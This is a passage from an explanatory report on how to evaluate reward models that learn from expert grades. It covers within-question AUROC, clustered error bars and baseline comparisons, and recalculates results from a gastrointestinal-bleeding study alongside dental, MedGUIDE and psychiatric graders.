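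To calculate the within-question AUROC, researchers compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, then average over questions. They exclude questions whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Zhou and colleagues weight the remaining questions equally, while Chen and colleagues weight each by its number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The choice can matter because a question with 55 correct and 55 incorrect answers has 3,025 pairs, while one with 109 correct and one incorrect has only 109. Grading one answer per question is the cheapest way to measure accuracy, but it yields no pairs, so testing how well a reward model chooses among answers to the same question requires several answers per question.

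A single correlation can mislead in the same way. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, partly because GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. For choices between two responses, having GPT-5 compare them directly instead of scoring each alone raised the share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%.

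Differences between questions are still useful to a filter. In the example, discarding every answer below 0.5 removes all the answers to B and raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by using each of six reward models to select the best-scoring 30% of responses to 378 prompts. They then selected again after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, which leaves the order within a prompt unchanged. The kept responses became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A report of results should therefore include both the pooled figure, for decisions about filters, and the within-question figure, for decisions about selection.

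### Error bars when answers share a question

The effective sample size, used above to divide a grading budget, also shows how precise a test result is. For *n* answers in total, *m* per question and a correlation of *r* between results on the same question, it is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With 1,430 answers, 110 per question, and a correlation of 0.2 within each question, the effective sample size is 1,430/22.8, or about 63. If the measured accuracy is 90%, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.6 points when all 1,430 answers are treated as independent, but ±7.4 points with an effective sample size of 63.

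Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of language models, the differences between their results on questions in the same subject had a correlation of only 0.0002, but this raised the variance by 19%.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how much correlated errors on the same question add to the uncertainty. For each question, the calculation adds up the differences between each answer's result (1 or 0) and the overall accuracy. It then squares these totals, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by *n*, the total number of answers. If errors on a question tend to occur together, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.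 On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44.

AUROC and balanced accuracy are not simple averages, so researchers usually use a bootstrap for them. With 13 questions, the procedure is:

1. Draw 13 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
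2. Take all the answers to each drawn question and recalculate the measure.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose a reward model is 95% accurate on twelve questions and 30% accurate on the thirteenth, for an average of 90%. The question-level bootstrap gives an interval from 80% to 95%, because each resample's average depends mainly on how often the thirteenth question is drawn. Resampling individual answers would give about 88% to 92%, because every resample would contain roughly the same share of answers to that question.

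Thirteen questions are few even for this method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known accuracies and found that both clustered standard errors and bootstraps gave intervals that were too narrow. A Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy, came closest to the nominal coverage. If the test contains only one generator, resampling questions also can't show how results would vary between generators.

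Miller recommends comparing two reward models on the same answers by calculating the difference between their results on each question. If each model has a standard error of 3.8 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, compared with 5.4 if researchers ignore the pairing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does both clustered and paired calculations.

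### Four comparisons

A reward model's result means little without four others on the same test answers.

| Comparison | How it works | If the reward model does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rule | Gives every answer the same verdict or score | Its result may come from the base rate |
| Question or generator identity | Scores an answer by the share of training answers to that question, or by that generator, that experts approved | It may know only which questions are easy or which generators are good |
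| Prompted judge | A general language model grades the answers from instructions | Training on the experts' grades brought no measurable gain |
| Second expert | Someone who did not help make the answer key grades the same answers | It has not exceeded a colleague's agreement with the key |

The identity rules can be hard to beat. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor of AI agents' success that took account of which agent was working, but treated all tasks as equally hard, had an AUROC of 0.715. Adding only the average difficulty of each task's benchmark raised it to 0.806. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems without reading them, using only how often the other solutions to the same problem were right. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only two solutions.

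If a rule scores each answer by the average grade of the other answers to the same question, incorrect answers score higher than correct ones. For example, if nine of ten answers are correct, each correct answer gets 8/9 and the incorrect one gets 9/9. Averaging only the grades of training answers avoids this. New questions have no training answers, so developers can instead train a second model on the questions alone and compare it with the reward model, which is trained on both questions and answers.

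A prompted judge is a fair comparison only if it knows the subject. Chen and colleagues model a judge without a reference answer as one that solves the question itself and checks whether the two answers match. If it solves a share *c* of questions with *k* possible answers, and its mistakes are spread evenly, its AUROC is at most

½ + (*ck* − 1) / [2(*k* − 1)]

Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of research mathematics questions with five options, which gives a limit of 0.542 on its within-question AUROC as a judge. Its measured value was 0.489. The limit held in four of the five cases tested, and the exception had only a pooled AUROC. It is therefore easy to beat a judge on questions it can't answer, and developers should compare their model with the strongest judge they can get.

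The second expert's results give a rough idea of how high a score the errors in the grades allow. Experts usually give yes-or-no verdicts, and the AUROC of such verdicts equals their balanced accuracy. The fair comparison is therefore between the expert's balanced accuracy and the reward model's at its chosen threshold. Comparing the expert's verdicts with the model's full AUROC credits the model for finer distinctions that the expert had no chance to make.

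### Testing on disputed answers

If two reward models agree on almost all of a random test set, most of the grading doesn't help distinguish them. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (January 2026), Luo, Cao and colleagues have experts or a strong language model grade only the answers on which reward models disagree most.

They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and chat, had language models write five responses to each, and scored the responses with ten reward models. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and responses 1 and 2 to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

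*D* = |(*s*<sub>A1</sub> − *s*<sub>A2</sub>) − (*s*<sub>B1</sub> − *s*<sub>B2</sub>)|

The disagreement between two reward models, A and B, is largest when A strongly prefers one response and B strongly prefers the other. Selecting the ten most disputed pairs of responses for each of the 45 pairings of reward models gave 450 test items, whereas judging every pair of responses would have required 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each item, and a Bradley-Terry model converted these choices into a ranking.

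The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the disputed items, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 24.9%. The models ranked very differently on RewardBench 2, where the worst model had done much better. In the examples Luo and colleagues examined, some models preferred short answers even when the question called for detail.

On a disputed item, one reward model is normally right and the other wrong, and the ten rates average 49.9%. A model with a rate of 24.9% is therefore not necessarily wrong on most items. Each rate is based on only 90 items, so the models in the middle, at 49.9%, 48.3% and 44.1%, are hard to rank. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their scores on the benchmark and their results at choosing among candidate responses in other tests, so the change in ranking here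 doesn't show that the benchmark is a poor guide to ordinary use.

The competition also measured general quality rather than correctness. Claude's instructions listed depth and clarity as well as accuracy. In one example, about whether lemmings follow each other off cliffs, both answers were accurate and Claude preferred the fuller one. Three researchers judged 200 of the items, and their majority vote matched Claude's verdict on 94.5% of them. This agreement supports Claude's verdicts on quality but not on specialist facts.

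Specialists could replace Claude in marking disputed clinical answers correct or incorrect. This would be a cheap way to find weaknesses, and the grades could also improve the model. Further training on 4,500 disputed pairs raised one reward model's score on RewardBench 2 from 0.568 to 0.599, although it got worse on two of the six categories. However, the method can't find mistakes that the reward models share. If they all give high scores to an answer with a transfusion threshold of 9 g/dL, there is no dispute and no specialist sees the answer. Specialists therefore also need to grade a random sample of undisputed answers.

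## A worked case: answers about upper gastrointestinal bleeding

The bleeding study used as an example so far is EVAL, short for "Expert-of-Experts Verification and Alignment". Giuffrè and colleagues report that their reward model gave the same grade as human experts to 87.9% of the answers from one new generator and 81.8% of those from another. They publish enough detail to recalculate most of their results, and recalculating changes some of them considerably.

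### Questions, answers and grades

Upper gastrointestinal bleeding has a mortality of up to 11%, and doctors follow the guidelines for it unevenly. Research cited in the study found that adherence to 20 recommended measures ranged from 14% to 96%, and only 30% of practitioners had ever used a recommended score to estimate a patient's risk. A language model that could answer questions about the guidelines could help if its mistakes could be caught.

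Five senior guideline authors from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region helped write the 13 questions. Nine questions ask for a recommendation, such as the haemoglobin level at which to transfuse. The other four each describe a patient. In one, a 75-year-old man who takes the blood thinner apixaban has just been treated for a bleeding ulcer, and the doctor wants to know how to manage him and when to restart the drug. The five experts also wrote their own answers to all 13 questions.

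Each generator answered each of the 13 questions ten times at each of eleven temperatures, from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, which gave 1,430 answers per generator. The prompts tied the length of each answer to the length of the longest expert answer to the same question, so length was probably less useful as a shortcut than it is in most collections.

Four medical experts independently gave each answer a single grade covering accuracy, directness and completeness, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The article doesn't report how they resolved two-two ties or how often they disagreed.

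The paper does report how often graders disagreed on a separate set of answers to the same questions, all generated at a temperature of 0.8. Two gastroenterologists graded these answers without knowing which generator wrote them, and a third broke the tie on 6.6%. If the first two made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong about 3.4% of the time. The four experts may have been less consistent on answers generated at higher temperatures, but grading errors probably explain only a few percentage points of the reward model's shortfall.

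### The generators

The training answers came from five configurations of three language models, and the test answers from two more.

| Set | Generator | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | PaLM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without guidelines; GPT-3.5 with American guidelines; GPT-3.5 with guidelines from all three regions | 7,150 |
| "Internal validation" | RAG-GPT-4: GPT-4 with guidelines from all three regions | 1,430 |
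| "External validation" | SFT-GPT-4o: GPT-4o after further training on guidelines | 1,430 |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The researchers first rewrote six guideline documents as plain text, including the tables and diagrams. GPT-3.5 could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so it received only the paragraph most similar to the question. The version of GPT-4 that the study describes could process 128,000 tokens, enough to receive the guidelines in three large pieces, one per region.

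Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a language model's training on chosen text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the American guidelines and used the European and Asia-Pacific ones to check the training. The fine-tuned model answered with no guideline text in its prompt.

Giuffrè and colleagues chose SFT-GPT-4o using a separate similarity ranking of 27 configurations, which they made with a fine-tuned version of ColBERT, a program that compares two texts token by token. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human-graded accuracy on the 13 questions, and SFT-GPT-4o came first on both measures.

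The reward model is OPT-350M with a linear head, and it has 350 million parameters. The trained version, which ZachariahPang released in *medical_reward_model* as a 1.32-gigabyte file, is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

### What was new to the reward model

These two tests used new generators but the same 13 questions, each of which had 550 graded answers in the training set. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that 1,000 to 10,000 graded question-answer pairs are enough for a moderately complex subject. Their 7,150 pairs fall within that range, but a model learns much less about medicine from 550 answers to one question than from one answer to each of 550 questions.

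RAG-GPT-4 was also only partly new. The training data included answers from GPT-4 without guidelines and from GPT-3.5 with the same three regions' guidelines, but none from GPT-4 with those guidelines. SFT-GPT-4o was further from the training data, which contained no answers from GPT-4o or from any fine-tuned generator.

The article mentions no separate validation set for the reward model. If the researchers used the RAG-GPT-4 answers to choose between versions of the model, the 87.9% is slightly too high.

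### Agreement at different temperatures

Giuffrè and colleagues use the human grades to divide the temperatures into three ranges. Below 1.2, more than 80% of answers were correct, and above 1.6, fewer than 20% were. *Validation of Guideline-Aligned Large Language Models for Safe Clinical Decision Making*, Giuffrè's doctoral thesis, reprints the study's methods and results and also lists the agreement at each temperature. The table combines the two sources. The "correct" columns also give the score of a rule that accepts every answer.

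| Temperature | Answers per generator | RAG-GPT-4: correct | RAG-GPT-4: agreement | SFT-GPT-4o: correct | SFT-GPT-4o: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 780 | 88.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 74.4% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 390 | 51.0% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 82.8% |
| Above 1.6 | 260 | 12.1% | 99.2% | 4.2% | 99.2% |
| All | 1,430 | 64.1% | 87.9% | 67.0% | 81.2% |

The reward model agreed almost perfectly with the graders at temperatures above 1.6, where most answers were wrong. Rejecting every answer would have matched the graders 87.9% of the time for RAG-GPT-4 and 95.8% for SFT-GPT-4o, so the model did better than that. But text generated at such temperatures tends to be incoherent, and spotting incoherence takes little medical knowledge.

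A hospital would run its generator at a low temperature, so the top row is the most relevant to practice. In that row, the reward model scored two points higher than the accept-everything rule on RAG-GPT-4's answers and 15 points lower on SFT-GPT-4o's. This isn't visible in the overall figure of 81%, which averages the low temperatures with other temperature ranges where bad answers are common and easier to recognise.

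For RAG-GPT-4, agreement was lowest at a temperature of 1.2, where it fell to 64.6% from 89.2% at 1.0. For SFT-GPT-4o, agreement stayed between 73% and 77% up to 1.2, then rose steadily to 100% at 2.0.

### Rebuilding the counts

The article also reports agreement separately for correct and incorrect answers. For SFT-GPT-4o, these percentages fit the totals, and only one set of whole numbers fits them closely.

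| Temperature | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, rejected | Incorrect, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 505 | 191 | 75 | 9 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 189 | 62 | 134 | 5 |
| Above 1.6 | 10 | 1 | 248 | 1 |
| All | 704 | 254 | 457 | 15 |

The model and the graders agree on 1,161 answers (704 + 457), or 81.2%. The average of the eleven figures in Giuffrè's thesis is also 81.2%, so the published 81.8% seems to be a small error.

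The article's agreement percentages for RAG-GPT-4 are inconsistent. At temperatures between 1.2 and 1.6, it reports that the reward model agreed with graders on 68.8% of correct answers and 97.1% of inaccurate ones. About half of these 390 answers were correct, so overall agreement should be about 83%, but the article reports 76.2%.

The figures are consistent if they are percentages of the model's verdicts rather than the graders'. The model would then have accepted 288 answers, of which 198 (68.8%) were correct, and rejected 102, of which 99 (97.1%) were incorrect. It would have agreed with the graders on 297 of the 390 answers (76.2%), and 201 answers would have been correct, two more than the published accuracy implies. On this reading, the reward model caught 99 of 189 incorrect answers, or 52%, whereas the article suggests it caught 97%.

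The rejection-sampling results described below support the second reading. Choosing the highest-scoring of five answers in this temperature range raised SFT-GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points and RAG-GPT-4's by four. A gain of only four points would be surprising if the reward model really rejected 97% of RAG-GPT-4's mistakes.

Below 1.2, the article reports 90% for RAG-GPT-4's correct answers and 67% for its inaccurate ones. Neither reading of these percentages reproduces both the 90.0% agreement and the 88.0% share of correct answers. Above 1.6, the model and the graders disagreed on only two answers, so the choice of reading makes little difference.

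If the counts are right, the reward model made opposite kinds of mistakes on the two generators' answers. Between 1.2 and 1.6, it accepted nearly half of RAG-GPT-4's incorrect answers and rejected about 1% of its correct ones. For SFT-GPT-4o, it accepted only 4% of the incorrect answers and rejected 25% of the correct ones. Generally lower scores for SFT-GPT-4o's answers would produce this pattern, and in that case a new decision threshold might correct some of the errors. Testing this requires the scores themselves, not just the published verdicts of "good" and "bad".

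### Comparison with simple rules

The reward model can still be useful even though it falls below the accept-everything rule. Of SFT-GPT-4o's 780 answers below temperature 1.2, 84 were incorrect. The rule would accept all 84, while the model accepted nine and rejected the other 75. However, the model also rejected 191 correct answers. Using it is worthwhile if accepting an incorrect answer is more than 191/75, or about 2.5, times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That may well be the case for a transfusion threshold, provided the doctor can look elsewhere when the system withholds an answer.

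Another useful comparison is a rule based only on temperature, which would label every answer generated at 1.6 or below as good and every other answer as bad.

| | RAG-GPT-4 | SFT-GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 87.9% | 81.2% |
| Temperature rule | 77.9% | 83.6% |

On RAG-GPT-4's answers the reward model scores ten points higher than the rule, so it must have learned something about the text beyond how random it looks. On SFT-GPT-4o's answers the rule is slightly ahead, but this depends on the cut-off. A rule that accepts only answers below 1.2 would score 75.8% on these answers. However, someone choosing between the two cut-offs on RAG-GPT-4's answers would have picked 1.6, which scores 77.9%, over 1.2, which scores 77.3%.

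The rule's errors are also more dangerous, because it accepts 223 of SFT-GPT-4o's 472 incorrect answers, while the reward model accepts 15. Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, is 85% for the reward model and 76% for the rule. However, the reward model scores lower than the rule on these answers by plain agreement, the measure that Giuffrè and colleagues report in their abstract.

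These gaps are all imprecise because the answers come from only 13 questions. Each question contributes 60 answers per generator below temperature 1.2, so the model rejected about as many correct answers (191) as three questions supply. It may have judged ten questions well and three badly. If so, its 15-point deficit against the accept-everything rule depends largely on which 13 questions the experts happened to write.

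### Choosing the best of five answers

The study also used the reward model for rejection sampling, testing one, three, five, seven and ten candidate answers per question. Accuracy kept rising with the number of candidates, but the researchers settled on five to limit computation. The table shows the share of answers that the human graders approved.

| Temperature | RAG-GPT-4: one answer | RAG-GPT-4: best of five | SFT-GPT-4o: one answer | SFT-GPT-4o: best of five |
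|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 51.0% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 79.6% |
| Above 1.6 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| Overall, as published | 51.1% | 55.9% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Overall, weighted by answers | 64.1% | 67.9% | 67.0% | 72.7% |

(For SFT-GPT-4o's single answers, the article's table has 65.0% and 4.3% where its text has 64.4% and 4.2%. The text's figures reproduce the published improvements, so they appear here.)

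Three of the four published overall figures are close to plain averages of the three ranges, even though the lowest range has three times as many answers as the highest. The fourth, 51.1%, is a little above the plain average of 50.4%. The published improvements are calculated in two different ways. For RAG-GPT-4, the 9.39% is the relative increase from 51.1% to 55.9%. For SFT-GPT-4o, the relative increase from 52.9% to 59.8% would be 13%, but the article gives 8.36%, which nearly matches the increase when each range is weighted by its number of answers. Weighting both models' results this way gives relative improvements of about 6% for RAG-GPT-4 and 8% for SFT-GPT-4o, or roughly four and six percentage points.

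Even these averages cover a mixture of temperatures that nobody would use in practice. Below 1.2, the gain was one percentage point for either generator, which is less than one of the 78 combinations of question and temperature in that range. Lowering the temperature helped more than adding the reward model. SFT-GPT-4o reached 89.3% at low temperatures with one answer and no reward model, while the largest gain from the reward model only raised it from 64.4% to 79.6%.

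In Giuffrè's thesis, rejection sampling raised accuracy in high-temperature regimes from 12.1% to 24.0%, which still left three-quarters of the chosen answers wrong. The abstract says rejection sampling reached 98%, but that figure is the relative increase, which is easy to misread when the starting accuracy is low.

The gain at low temperatures was small even though the reward model seemed to filter answers well there. It accepted 514 of SFT-GPT-4o's answers at temperatures below 1.2, and 98% of them were correct. If good and bad answers were spread evenly over the questions, almost every group of five would contain at least one accepted answer, and the chosen answer would be correct about 98% of the time, rather than the observed 90.3%.

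This is probably because the mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. A generator at a low temperature tends to repeat itself, so when it gets a question wrong, all five candidates are often wrong. The reward model can reject them all but has no correct answer to choose. The results at temperatures above 1.6 also suggest that errors cluster by question. With 12.1% of RAG-GPT-4's answers correct, five independent candidates would include a correct one 48% of the time, and the reward model recognised nearly every correct answer in that range. Yet the chosen answer was correct only 24% of the time.

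### The trainees' questions

A further test used questions absent from training. Giuffrè and colleagues collected 117 questions from 82 trainee doctors who treated simulated patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding. The simulations were part of a trial of GutGPT, which Shung (2023) describes as a system that predicts a patient's risk and uses the guidelines to answer questions. All 27 configurations answered each question at a temperature of 0.8, with the full case details in the prompt. Two gastroenterologists graded the answers, and a third settled the 9.5% on which they disagreed.

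The article puts the reward model's results on these questions in its supplement, and its main text mentions only that a gap between the model and human graders persists. Giuffrè's thesis reports them all. The reward model's agreement with the human graders ranged from 26.5%, on answers from a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-2-13B, to 88.9%, on answers from OpenAI's o1 with retrieval. Agreement was 85.5% for RAG-GPT-4 and 82.1% for SFT-GPT-4o. Accepting every answer would have given 80.3% and 84.6%, respectively.

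Over all 3,159 answers, agreement comes to 64.9%, compared with 59.0% for accepting everything. The results vary strongly with how familiar the generator was.

| Generators | Configurations | Accept everything | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 3 | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| New, not fine-tuned | 15 | 57.0% | 66.6% |
| New, fine-tuned | 9 | 61.4% | 58.2% |

(The grouping treats GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the same generators that supplied training answers, although their exact versions may have changed. It uses the published counts of correct answers, two of which don't match the percentages printed beside them.)

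Familiar and fine-tuned generators were right about equally often, but the reward model's agreement with the graders was 18 points lower on the fine-tuned ones. This gap can't be explained by weak language models alone, because agreement was also low for fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models. It averaged 70.8% across five such configurations, nine points below the score from accepting every answer. For the seven new configurations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without fine-tuning, agreement averaged 80.9%, which is 3.5 points above the score from accepting every answer. No fine-tuned generator contributed training answers, so a reward model that depends partly on a generator's style would be expected to produce this pattern. The pattern also matches the poor result on SFT-GPT-4o's low-temperature answers.

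The top row is the study's best evidence that the reward model learned something transferable. The model beat the accept-everything rule by more than 14 points on answers to new questions from generators it had seen in training. However, the new questions were fairly similar to the training ones. They came from five standard scenarios of the same condition, so many probably concerned the same decisions about transfusion, drugs and the timing of endoscopy. Some asked only for a fact from the case, such as a laboratory value, which a grader can check without knowing any medicine.

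### The researchers' case

Giuffrè and colleagues present the similarity ranking and the reward model as two layers of a safety system. A hospital would first use the ranking to find a good configuration, then use the reward model to catch the remaining bad answers. They argue that higher temperatures may help a language model reason about complicated patients but also make it invent more facts, and that the reward model can recover part of the lost accuracy. They also expect the method to work for any condition that has clear guidelines and experts willing to write reference answers.

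The recalculated figures support part of this. On SFT-GPT-4o's answers, the reward model accepted only 15 of 472 incorrect ones, and best-of-five selection recovered a good deal of accuracy at temperatures between 1.2 and 1.6. The argument for high temperatures has less support, because accuracy fell with each higher temperature range for both test generators, and the questions included four clinical cases.

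The researchers do not promise that their results will hold for entirely different clinical questions, because other conditions may have less standardised guidelines, more complex decisions, or judgements that are harder to grade. They also note that the trainees were treating simulated patients, so their questions only approximate those asked in a working emergency department.

### The split that would have tested new questions

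The existing graded answers would have allowed a much stricter test, leave-one-question-out validation on the two new generators, RAG-GPT-4 and SFT-GPT-4o. In each of 13 rounds, a reward model would be trained on the five training generators' answers to twelve questions (5 × 12 × 110 = 6,600 answers) and would then score the new generators' 220 answers to the remaining question. Each of the 2,860 test answers would be scored by a model trained without any answers to that question or from that generator.

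These answers and their grades are the same as in the published tests, so the difference between the published agreement and the new figure would show how much the reward model relied on having seen the questions. Training on 8% fewer answers would also have a small effect on the difference. No expert would have to grade anything, and training a 350-million-parameter model 13 times takes little computing power.

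Some questions overlap and should be left out of training together. One clinical case includes the question of whether a 30-year-old woman with a haemoglobin of 12 g/dL needs a transfusion. A model trained on graded answers to that case would also learn something about the haemoglobin question. Two other questions concern ulcers that bleed again after treatment, and two more concern acid-suppressing drugs.

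The same 13 rounds could also show whether the reward model can tell good answers from bad ones to the same question. The answers compared should come from the same temperature, since a model could otherwise succeed by recognising the garbled text that high temperatures produce. At low temperatures, many groups of ten answers will be all correct or all incorrect and will have to be excluded.

Even a good result would apply only to upper gastrointestinal bleeding, and with 13 questions the error bars would be wide. A test on asthma, or on bleeding questions from a real emergency department, needs new questions and new grades. Because the trained model is public, any group of specialists could run that test without repeating the original work. For 200 new questions with two answers each, each expert would grade 400 answers, fewer than the 550 that each of the four original experts graded for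 a single training question.

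## Other reward models trained on clinicians' judgements

The bleeding study's main tests used the same 13 questions as its training set. Other medical projects withheld questions from training, and some compared their grader with general language models. The clinicians' role also varied. For a dental classifier and for MedGUIDE, people rated the training material. For graders of psychiatric and general medical answers, clinicians wrote or revised the criteria, but a general language model produced most of the labels, so it matters more that these graders are later checked against clinicians' judgements.

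### A classifier for harmful dental advice

In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model can flag harmful advice. They wrote 30 questions of the kind patients ask online, a third of which contained false information or asked about harmful treatments. Six language models answered them in Polish and English, five times each, sometimes with an added safety instruction. Two dentists labelled all 2,700 answers without knowing which model had written them.

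An answer counted as harmful if it could injure the patient, gave wrong guidance on drugs, contradicted modern medical knowledge or failed to refer a possible emergency to urgent care. This definition is close to "incorrect", except that it usually doesn't cover incomplete answers. The dentists agreed well on harm (kappa 0.72) but less well on "hallucinations", defined as factual errors or invented terms (kappa 0.39). The researchers trained the classifier on the harm labels.

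An answer was labelled harmful for training if either dentist judged it harmful. Suppose each dentist independently misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The combined labels would then miss 4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag almost 10% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on these labels will tend to flag too many answers, which the researchers considered the safer mistake.

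The classifier uses an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to convert the question and answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, then learns a curved boundary between the harmful and harmless answers. Training doesn't change the embedding model, so the classifier can only use distinctions that those numbers already contain.

Mysior and colleagues set aside 600 answers from two generators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Polish model PLLuM-12b. They split the other 2,100 by question, so the 420 test answers share no question with the 1,680 training answers. At 70 answers per question, the test set covers only six questions. (The article does not say whether a question and its translation counted as one. If they didn't, training may have included English versions of some Polish test questions.)

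The published test recall of 0.64 is the classifier's overall accuracy, not the share of harmful answers it caught. It averages the recall on harmful and harmless answers, weighted by class size, which is equivalent to accuracy. The error counts confirm this. The classifier flagged 122 harmless answers and missed 28 harmful ones, so it was right about 270 of 420, or 64%. Calling every answer harmless would be more accurate if fewer than 150 of the test answers were harmful. Whatever the number of harmful answers, these error counts mean that balanced accuracy was at most 68%.

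In cross-validation on the training questions, the same measure was 0.74. The cross-validation kept all answers to a question in the same fold, so both figures describe unseen questions. This counts against Mysior and colleagues' explanation that the drop reflects the difficulty of unseen questions. Part of the drop probably comes from choosing the best of 16 settings on the cross-validation results. Chance could explain the rest, because with six questions and a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same question, the test accuracy has a standard error of about nine points.

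The 600 answers from the withheld generators mainly test whether the classifier generalises to new generators, because they answer the same 30 questions, 24 of which were in the training set. On Claude's English answers, the classifier's kappa was 0.56 with one dentist and 0.49 with the other. On Claude's Polish answers, it was 0.37 and 0.32, even though the researchers had developed the classifier with more Polish than English answers. On PLLuM's answers, the dentists agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.98), but the classifier's kappa with them was about 0.34, so disagreement between the dentists can't explain its mistakes there.

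About 120 of these answers belong to the six test questions. Reporting the results for them separately would show how the classifier performs when both the question and the generator are new. On the published evidence, the classifier might help a dentist decide which answers to check first, but it is too inaccurate to approve answers on its own.

### MedGUIDE's ratings of test questions

MedGUIDE's reward model rates multiple-choice questions rather than answers. Language models wrote 16,000 questions from 55 decision trees in American cancer guidelines, and the reward model helped choose which to keep. It learned from ratings of 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, such as whether the patient is realistic and whether the answer marked correct is safe.

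*MedGUIDE* calls its six raters medical experts, but its appendix lists a third-year medical student and five people from programmes in biology, bioengineering and population health, all aged 24 to 28. None is listed as an oncologist. Their ratings may be careful, but they are weak evidence of whether a cancer treatment is right.

The only published measure of the reward model's accuracy is a mean squared error of 0.28 on validation data, equivalent to a typical error of about half a point. Whether this is good depends on how much the ratings varied, which the paper doesn't report. If their standard deviation was 0.7, always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of 0.49, and the reward model would have explained about 43% of the variation. If the standard deviation was 0.55, always predicting the average would give 0.30, almost as good as the reward model.

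The figure is also likely optimistic. The developers searched over five language models, four learning rates and up to 16 epochs, and the paper reports no separate test set. Each decision tree has about 290 questions, so a random validation set would also contain many questions from trees that supplied training questions.

Four prompted language models rated the questions on five general criteria, such as clarity and grammar. Human annotators reviewed 500 of those questions and agreed with the ratings more than 96% of the time. The trained model's clinical ratings needed checking more, but the paper describes no expert check of them.

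A question stayed in the collection if its lowest score was above 2 and its average was above 3, and 7,747 questions passed. Human raters gave whole numbers, so a question they rated needed a lowest score of at least 3, while one scored by the reward model could pass with a predicted lowest score of 2.1.

None of the ten criteria covers whether a question gives away its answer, so the ratings cannot reflect it. The paper illustrates its method with a question that has this fault. It describes a leukaemia patient for whom "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide" as consolidation therapy, then asks for the appropriate consolidation therapy, and the correct option is arsenic trioxide.

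### ClinRM and its 521 pairs

ClinRM, the psychiatric grader, was trained on machine-generated examples. Five psychiatrists wrote its rubric. GPT-5 then produced multiple-choice questions from 4,474 psychiatry articles, along with reference answers, explanations and variants aimed at particular criteria. This gave 18,569 scored examples in total. The rubric gives 0 or 2 points for each of five clinical criteria: causes, symptoms, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and treatment. It adds or subtracts one point each for clarity and organisation.

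*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* reports that five clinical experts compared 1,857 of the training examples with their source articles and judged 83.1% acceptable. If the rest are similar, about 3,100 of the 18,569 examples are faulty.

The test material differed more from the grader's training data than in the dental or bleeding studies. The 521 questions came from medical exam collections rather than from the articles, and the answers came from Qwen3-8B instead of GPT-5. For each question, three clinicians scored two responses without knowing which model had written them. They agreed reasonably well on the five clinical criteria, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.89. The researchers compared the clinicians' majority preference with ClinRM's, leaving out every pair that was a tie for either the clinicians or ClinRM.

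But each pair consisted of one response from the original Qwen3-8B and one from a version trained to raise ClinRM's scores. The clinicians usually preferred the trained version, so a rule that always chose it would also often agree with them. The table's last column gives an estimate of how often, based on the published shares of responses that improved and worsened.

| Criterion | Pairs compared | ClinRM agreed with clinicians | Always choosing the trained version |
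|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 205 | 71.7% | 69% |
| Clarity | 152 | 100% | 96% |
| Organisation | 72 | 97.2% | 95% |

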